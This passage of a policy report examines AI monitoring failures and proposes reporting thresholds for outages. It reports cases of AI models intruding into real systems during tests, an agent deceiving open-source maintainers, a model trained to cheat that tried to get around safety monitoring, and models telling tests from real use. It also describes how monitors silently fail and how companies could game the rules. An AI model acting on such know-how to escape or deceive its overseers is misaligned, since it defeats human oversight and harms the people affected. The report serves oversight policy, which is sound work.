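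Anthropic found a larger gap in its evaluations, the tests it runs to measure what models can do. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic explains that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began the investigation that found the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed environment during one of OpenAI's evaluations.

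Anthropic then stopped some of the work, as a mine must when a methane monitor fails. It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, its own cybersecurity evaluations briefly, and its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before restarting its own evaluations, it installed a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August it had also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. No AI rule required the pause or set conditions for ending it, so the company decided whether to pause and when to resume.

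More coverage will not help if people disregard the alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. Enbridge's control centre staff made a similar mistake when they attributed genuine leak alarms to a gap in the oil.

### What METR's review adds

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has examined how companies monitor their agents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. During those months, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

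Anthropic claimed in its Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

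This matters for the monitors because the models' limited capability is only a temporary protection. As models improve, claims of low risk will have to rest more on safeguards, in which METR's reviewers had less confidence. But the review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions before publication.

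There are good reasons to withhold some details, since publishing a monitor's weaknesses would help people exploit them, but redaction can also remove information that outsiders need. When Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the draft risk report, the review criticised the complete redaction of one incident that it judged among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that an abstract version could have been published. A law requiring confidential reports to a regulator would avoid much of this conflict.

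### Is a failed monitor reportable?

Three laws are the most relevant. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act requires similar reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and another for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains the second duty in detail.

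| Rule | Trigger closest to a failed monitor | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same kind of deception | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A malfunction that leads to serious harm | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | A July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
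| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days; between 2 and 15 for other incidents | Voluntary; the duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |

None of these rules lists the loss of monitoring as a reportable event. SB 53 has four reporting triggers, and three of them require harm. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) counts only if physical harm follows. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only if it results in actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

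The fourth trigger does not require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to report a model that falsifies the logs used to check its work, but does not have to report a logging software crash that lasts just as long and loses the same information.

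That distinction between a crash and deception is reasonable. A crash is evidence of bad software, but deception suggests the model may also work against other safeguards, including ones that still seem effective. A regulator would want to know about deception even if it lasted a minute. But the distinction is hard to apply when the monitor was off, because the developer may have no record of whether the model deceived anyone. In the case of the deleted jobs, the missing record would have settled whether SB 53 applied.

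The trigger would not cover the eleven-month classifier gap either, because people had configured the setting that caused it. It may not cover a model that deceives outsiders. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent used false accounts to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. It deceived the project's maintainers, which is different from deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring.

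SB 53 gives the state some other ways to learn of a weak monitor. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that promised continuous monitoring and did not provide it could face a penalty. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A known monitoring gap might appear in a summary, but an unknown one would cause the summary to understate the risk, as happened with Anthropic's first risk report.

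The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 treated "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A long classifier outage could plausibly have met that test before anyone was hurt. The amended Act instead follows California's narrower definition of a critical safety incident. This gives developers one definition for both states but removes the provision that came closest to covering failed monitors.

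The EU rules also depend mainly on consequences. Under the AI Act, a malfunction becomes a serious incident when it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A failed monitor could contribute to such an outcome, but something else would also have to go wrong. The code of practice also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured. Under the code, developers should also update a model's safety report if the grounds for accepting its risks have seriously weakened. A long outage might require such an update, but a duty to report the outage itself would be clearer.

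Like other limits that start at discovery, these deadlines don't limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. If the classifier gap had been reportable in California, the developer would have had 15 days to report it after finding it in April 2026, when it had already lasted eleven months. A report by that deadline would still have come months before the public disclosure on 14 August.

### The 2026 stress test

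Gomez and colleagues tested whether incident criteria would pick out the events that ought to concern governments. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on rules from fields such as finance and public health, and applied them in sequence to ten AI incidents. The criteria cover:

- whether AI was a cause;
- whether the incident is within scope;
- whether it is of a type that needs immediate escalation, such as help with a weapon;
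- whether it belongs to a pattern;
- what harm it did and how severe that was;
- whether it could spread across borders;
- whether it did irreversible harm across borders;
- whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

Five of the ten incidents met the criteria for escalation to international coordination, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. Two met the criteria for an alert, and three were discarded.

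One of the discarded incidents involved monitoring. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The incident failed the first criterion, that AI caused the harm, because AI was only a possible means of detecting the danger. A test with this requirement will tend to exclude monitor failures, since a broken leak detector does not cause the leak and a disabled filter does not generate the dangerous answer.

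The researchers also considered including the time it took to detect an incident, but left it out because it depends on the monitoring infrastructure, not the incident. That makes sense for ranking harms, but without it, even their broader criteria would probably have excluded the eleven-month classifier gap, because the review found no weapon assistance that would call for immediate escalation and there was no narrowly avoided accident to count as a near miss.

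Gomez and colleagues mainly criticize current law because most reporting triggers in SB 53 and the EU AI Act require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon but be unable to find out what that person does next. They argue for earlier escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm. They point to international health rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. The argument is strong for weapon assistance but weaker for a stopped monitor, which may create only a small chance of missing something severe.

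Incident laws are also hard to apply to low monitoring coverage and to harms that have no clear beginning or end, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a large population. If a monitor reviews 0.2 per cent of some activity every day, no incident occurs on any particular day, so the developer has nothing to report under a rule based on events. Grouping related incidents by root cause would not help, because there would be no incidents to group.

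The severity scale also had gaps. Sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots both scored three out of five in several categories, but neither reached the severe-harm threshold of four in any category. The paper still records both as escalated on severity after the researchers combined many smaller cases. This suggests that the outcome depended on judgement as well as the written criteria.

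In the exercise, researchers worked through descriptions of ten past incidents and then varied the facts. They assessed the law as it stood in April 2026. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently and that ten incidents cannot represent every type of risk. All ten had already been publicly reported, and none involved only a monitor that had stopped working. The study can therefore show how the criteria apply to known incidents, but not how many silent monitoring failures they would miss.

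Its argument for mandatory reporting applies especially well to those failures. Developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it, while outsiders who could judge the harm may not know that anything happened. The public may never see any sign that a monitor is off. Contractors on Anthropic's platforms could have used the models for eleven months without realising that a filter was missing, and no regulator could have learned of it from them.

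## Applying outage thresholds to AI monitoring

Current AI laws mostly require developers to report only after harm or deception has occurred, so lawmakers would have to write a new rule to cover failed monitors. They could adapt most of it from industrial rules. Time limits in minutes would be the hardest part to reuse, because an AI monitor can lose a small part of its coverage for months without failing completely.

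### Proposals for reporting near misses

Published proposals mostly concern near misses, events that could easily have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Dixon and Frase to make developers report every AI incident, however minor, and near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting problems after a model's release, and notes that such systems in other fields collect reports of equipment malfunctions as well as near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for easy reporting channels inside organisations that use AI, and protection for staff who raise a problem.

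Governments have adopted little of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument with a binding duty to report near misses. The EU code of practice defines the term but leaves the developer to judge whether a near miss has seriously undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. If it has, the EU's AI Office learns of it fastest through an update to a safety document, not through an incident report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now grades incident reporting partly on whether it explicitly covers near misses.

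A duty to report near misses would still not cover most monitor failures. If a filter is off for a week and nobody asks for anything dangerous in that time, there is no near miss to report. The malfunction reports in the California proposal come closer to covering such failures.

Gomez and colleagues come closest to an outage threshold. They propose "tolerance-based monitoring" for harms with no clear beginning, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. Developers would measure the normal level of a problem and report a spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a set limit. The idea comes from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and the Bank of England requires firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

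The threshold below applies a similar tolerance to the monitoring itself. It is new to this report, and all its numbers are assumptions.

### Knowing that an AI monitor has failed

The industrial definition of "inoperable" applies well to AI monitoring, since a classifier that runs but no longer recognises dangerous requests cannot perform its function. This failure is hard to notice because a classifier may become less accurate after an update to the model it reviews, and it will keep labelling text as harmless without any fault message.

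Developers therefore need to test monitors regularly on examples they should flag. If a working monitor catches 90 per cent of these examples and a damaged one catches 70 per cent, the developer would treat a monitor as inoperable when it catches fewer than 80 per cent in a test.

| Known cases in each test | Chance that a healthy monitor fails | Chance that a damaged monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
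| 10 | 7% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 2% |

With daily tests, the smaller set would give a false alarm about every two weeks, and the larger set about one every three years. The larger set would also nearly always catch the damaged monitor on the first day. A rule that only required developers to "test regularly" would allow either set.

The test cases also have to enter by the same route as real traffic. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, the classifiers could have passed every test that did not go through the contractor platforms. Similarly, technicians testing a leak detector would miss a failed sensor if they injected the test signal downstream of it.

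Testing a monitor on known cases doesn't show how it handles problems that nobody has thought of. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those were service incidents of many kinds, so the figure doesn't measure how often safety monitors miss something. But it suggests that a complaint from a user or employee should prompt a check of the monitor, even if the monitor passed its last test.

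Once someone finds a fault in an AI monitor, the developer would have firm evidence of when the outage began much more often than a reactor operator would. Software records show when a setting changed, and a developer who keeps old versions of a classifier can run the same known cases through each one to find the update that damaged it. A rule could therefore measure the outage from its actual start and still count the reporting deadline from discovery.

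The end of an outage also needs a definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template has entries for an incident's start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them. A monitor's outage could be counted as over when the monitor works again, or when someone has finished reviewing what it missed, perhaps weeks later. The first is better for measuring the outage, because the backlog of unreviewed activity stops growing then.

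### From minutes to unreviewed actions

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions an hour, and a monitor is meant to review all of them. If the monitor stops completely for 20 minutes, about 333,000 actions go unreviewed. If a faulty update instead leaves 5 per cent of actions unmonitored for 72 hours, the total is 3.6 million.

The nuclear industry's draft guide sets a limit of 15 minutes for a total loss. If the company had to report any total loss longer than that, it would report the first failure but not the second, although the second left almost 11 times as many actions unreviewed. It would not have to report the second failure under the 25 per cent threshold for warning sirens either.

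The obvious alternative is to count the unreviewed actions. To choose a limit, a regulator can adapt the risk calculation for reactor outages. The expected number of harmful actions that slip through because of an outage is

missed harmful actions = unreviewed actions × chance that an action is seriously harmful × share that the monitor would have caught.

Assume that one action in 100 million is seriously harmful, that a working monitor catches 80 per cent of those, and that the regulator wants a report of any outage expected to cause at least 0.01 missed harmful actions. The limit is then 1.25 million unreviewed actions (0.01 divided by 80 per cent of one in 100 million). At one million actions an hour, an outage that left every action unreviewed would reach the limit in 75 minutes, and one that left 5 per cent unreviewed would reach it in 25 hours.

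An agent that can only read files is less dangerous than one that can change a live payment system, so each unreviewed action needs a weight that reflects what the agent was able to do. In principle, the weight is the expected harm from that action divided by the expected harm from an ordinary one. For example, an action might count as 0.1 if the agent can only read files, 1 if it can change code that people check before use, and 10 if it can change live systems or reach the open internet.

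| Monitoring failure | What the agents could do | Unreviewed actions | Weighted total | 15-minute rule for total loss | Limit of 1.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss for 20 minutes | Change code that people check | 333,000 | 333,000 | Report | No report |
| 5% gap for 72 hours | Change code that people check | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | No report | Report |
| Total loss for 10 minutes | Change live systems | 167,000 | 1.67 million | No report | Report |
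| 5% gap for 72 hours | Only read files | 3.6 million | 360,000 | No report | No report |

The weights should depend on what the agents could have done, because without the reviews nobody knows what they did. They should also reflect the permissions the agents actually had. In the case of the deleted computing jobs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, old instructions led an agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, so a weight based on the official permissions would have been too low.

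The same calculation can set how long an outage may last, as the technical specifications do for reactors. At a million actions an hour, a total loss of monitoring reaches the limit after 12.5 hours for agents that only read files, 75 minutes for agents that change checked code, and 7.5 minutes for agents that can change live systems. A reactor's sump monitor has a limit of 30 days, but a similar limit would be hard to justify for AI monitoring because agents work much faster than most cracks grow.

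Counting activity also makes repeated failures easier to handle. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, but a regulator using an activity count can add together the unreviewed actions from each failure. If a monitor for ordinary agents failed for 14 minutes in every hour, the total would exceed the limit of 1.25 million during the sixth failure.

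The period over which the company adds up missed actions still matters. The company that takes a million actions an hour takes 720 million in 30 days, so a limit of 1.25 million over that period would allow it to miss only 0.17 per cent of them. It would make sense to apply that limit to single outages and to failures within the same day, and to set a higher limit for monthly totals.

A fixed number is also harder on large companies. A company whose agents take 100 million ordinary actions an hour would reach the limit after 45 seconds of a total loss of monitoring, or after about five days if monitoring covered 99.99 per cent of actions. This is partly fair, since more unreviewed actions mean more risk to the public, whichever company is responsible. But if the largest developers crossed the limit every week, their reports would soon become routine, so the regulator might have to raise the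 limit and rely on monthly figures for the smaller gaps.

### Saved logs as a substitute

The biggest advantage of AI monitoring over leak detection is that a company can review stored activity later, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts. After the 72-hour gap, the company in the example could run a repaired monitor over all 3.6 million actions.

Later review works as a compensatory measure only if the logs exist, the harm can still be dealt with at that point, and someone does the review. The employee's agents that deleted the computing jobs left no monitoring record. Anthropic had transcripts of its cybersecurity tests but did not start reviewing them until about three months after the first intrusion. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

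How long the company keeps its logs therefore matters as much as whether it keeps them. If a company kept logs for 30 days, as Anthropic plans to for its most capable models, but tested a monitor only every 90, a fault could stay hidden for 90 days, and the company would have deleted the logs from the first 60. Daily tests would leave plenty of time to examine the logs before they were deleted. Keeping logs longer would also help, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that storing users' data creates privacy risks, even after a company removes names.

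People may also take much longer to review the results than the software does to produce them. If the repaired monitor flagged one in 10,000 of the 3.6 million actions, people would have 360 cases to read. At about 50 cases a week, the number Anthropic's researchers receive, that would take about seven weeks.

Reviewing an AI agent's actions after a monitor outage should probably not remove the duty to report the outage. The review is valuable because it can show that nothing went wrong, but by then the agent may already have published a password or deleted a database. The NRC gives no credit for compensatory measures after an unplanned loss of an emergency facility, and the same approach would suit AI monitors. The company would report the outage on time and add the review's results later.

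A substitute that works during the outage deserves more credit. The company could require a person to approve each risky action, or remove the agents' access to live systems. Removing access reduces the weight from 10 to 1 or less, which automatically lengthens the permitted outage. A second AI monitor is a weaker backup if it uses the same model as the first, because both may miss the same things.

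### Missing failure rates

The limit of 1.25 million depends on the assumption that one action in 100 million is seriously harmful, and there is no agreed figure for that rate. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that none of the material it examined contained enough data to estimate such rates. It proposes a minimum standard of one record for every attempt, including, where possible, whether a safeguard blocked it.

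A rough incident rate is available for one narrow setting. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), models in Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and three of these, or about one in 47,000, led to intrusions into real websites. With the same 80 per cent detection rate and tolerance of 0.01, the reporting limit would be about 590 unmonitored runs.

Three events are too few to set the limit precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, which puts the limit between about 200 and 2,800 runs. Anthropic also considers cybersecurity tests unusually likely to produce this behaviour, and these models were running without their normal safeguards. The rate for an agent that tidies spreadsheets is presumably far lower, but how much lower is unknown.

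The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way whether or not a monitor is working. Unlike a pipe with a leak detector, a model might be able to tell that its monitor is off, or might guess from its setting. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the finding that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, and this model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in simulations. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the simulations Anthropic repeated with them.

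If harmful actions became ten times as common during an outage, the limit would fall from 1.25 million to 125,000, and the 20-minute outage would become reportable. People who misuse models might also exploit an outage if they noticed it. Both possibilities are reasons to keep a short time limit for total losses of monitoring alongside the activity count. A total loss is easier to notice than a 5 per cent gap, and it leaves no reviewed activity from the same period for comparison.

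### Secrecy, workload and gaming

Companies could object that public reports would reveal weak monitoring to attackers, and to future models through their training data. Confidential reports to the regulator would avoid most of this exposure, and the regulator could later publish totals and repaired faults. If everything stayed secret, other developers with the same fault might not learn of it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic discloses its failures partly so that other companies will check for similar gaps. A regulator could pass on such a warning without naming anyone.

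Reports could also overwhelm a small office, as they nearly did the NRC in the early 1980s. Sidhu and colleagues note that broader mandatory reporting adds work for the authorities, especially if people have to read each report. Suppose ten developers each have 50 monitoring faults a month, and each report takes an official two hours. That is 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time jobs. If only one fault in 50 passes the threshold, the office gets ten reports a month and needs only totals for the rest. This doesn't work if the threshold is wrong, so the office should expect to adjust it after the first year.

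A company that wanted to avoid reports could choose low weights, describe a failed monitor as merely degraded, or restart it just before the limit. Totals remove most of the benefit of restarting, and the regulator can itself set the weights and the test pass mark. The computer system should generate the records, because Buncefield's supervisors seldom logged faults they had already cleared. Someone outside the company must also be able to check the records, which would require access to the underlying logs and not just the company's own report, as Jurkovic and colleagues had.

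The most serious objection is that companies might monitor less to have less to report. If a rule requires a report only when a company monitors less than it promised, a company that promises to review every action and reviews 99 per cent has to report, while a company that promises to review only 0.2 per cent may never have to.

The regulator can avoid this by setting the required coverage itself, based on what the agents can do. Unmonitored activity then counts against the company whether the monitor broke or never existed. But if the rule required full coverage of all agents, a company that reviewed 0.2 per cent of a million ordinary actions an hour would cross the limit in about 75 minutes, every day. A more realistic rule would require nearly full coverage of agents that can change live systems and much less coverage of the others. Some companies would still restrict what their agents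 can do to avoid the stricter requirement, but that would make the agents safer.

If every report brings a fine, companies have a reason not to look for faults. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes Indian guidelines for a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. The regulator could follow that model for faults that companies find and report themselves, and fine only companies that hide outages or fail to test their monitors.

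### Call, summarise or pause

Depending on how a reporting rule for AI monitors is written, the same failure could require immediate notification, inclusion in a periodic summary of downtime, or a pause in risky work until the monitor is working again.

| Design | Total loss for 20 minutes | 5% gap for 72 hours | Filter off unnoticed for eleven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notification, using the activity limit | No call for ordinary agents; a call if they can change live systems | A call once staff discover that the gap has passed the limit | A call after eleven months |
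| Monthly summary | A small entry | A larger entry | Nothing for eleven months, then a correction |
| Duty to pause | Risky agents stop for 20 minutes | Risky agents in the unmonitored 5% stop once staff discover the gap | Nothing stops until someone finds the fault |

None of the three would have revealed the eleven-month gap sooner, because they all depend on the company knowing about the fault. Requiring companies to run known cases through every route would do more to reveal such gaps early than any reporting deadline.

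An immediate call is useful only if someone can act on it. An AI regulator might be able to warn other developers that use the same monitoring software, or ask a company to restrict its agents. The regulator could not review 3.6 million actions itself. A deadline of a day or more would probably be enough for most monitor failures. A call within the hour makes sense if the monitor failed while an agent was already behaving dangerously, or if the same fault may be affecting several companies.

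Summaries would arrive too late to help with any particular outage, but they would supply the missing data. Gomez and colleagues point out that tolerances require agreed categories and enough events, probably combined from several developers, to establish a baseline. A monthly summary could give the weighted number of unreviewed actions, the causes of the outages and the results of tests with known cases. After a year or two, the regulator could replace the assumed limit of 1.25 million with one based on experience.

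Only a pause reduces the danger during the outage itself. The methane rule takes this approach, which suits agents that can do irreversible damage within minutes. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the models continuously during cybersecurity tests, and to end a test if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. A duty to pause would also require them to end the test if the monitor fails.

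A restart would need conditions as well. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and returned those to use only after fixing them. Similarly, a company could be required to pass a 100-case test before its paused agents resumed.

A pause creates problems that the other designs avoid. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's records could leave both copies unusable, just as shutting down a reactor stresses its pipes. The rule should therefore let agents reach a safe stopping point. False alarms from the 10-case daily test would also force a healthy system to stop every two weeks, and staff would soon want to bypass the test, as workers did with the methane monitor at Upper Big Branch.

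The best starting point would probably be a duty to pause for the few agents that can do serious and irreversible harm, with monthly summaries for all monitored agents. Immediate notifications could begin with total losses and other large failures, then expand if the summaries showed the reporting threshold was too high. The strictest duty would then apply where a late report would be least useful, and the regulator wouldn't need to know the failure rates before starting.
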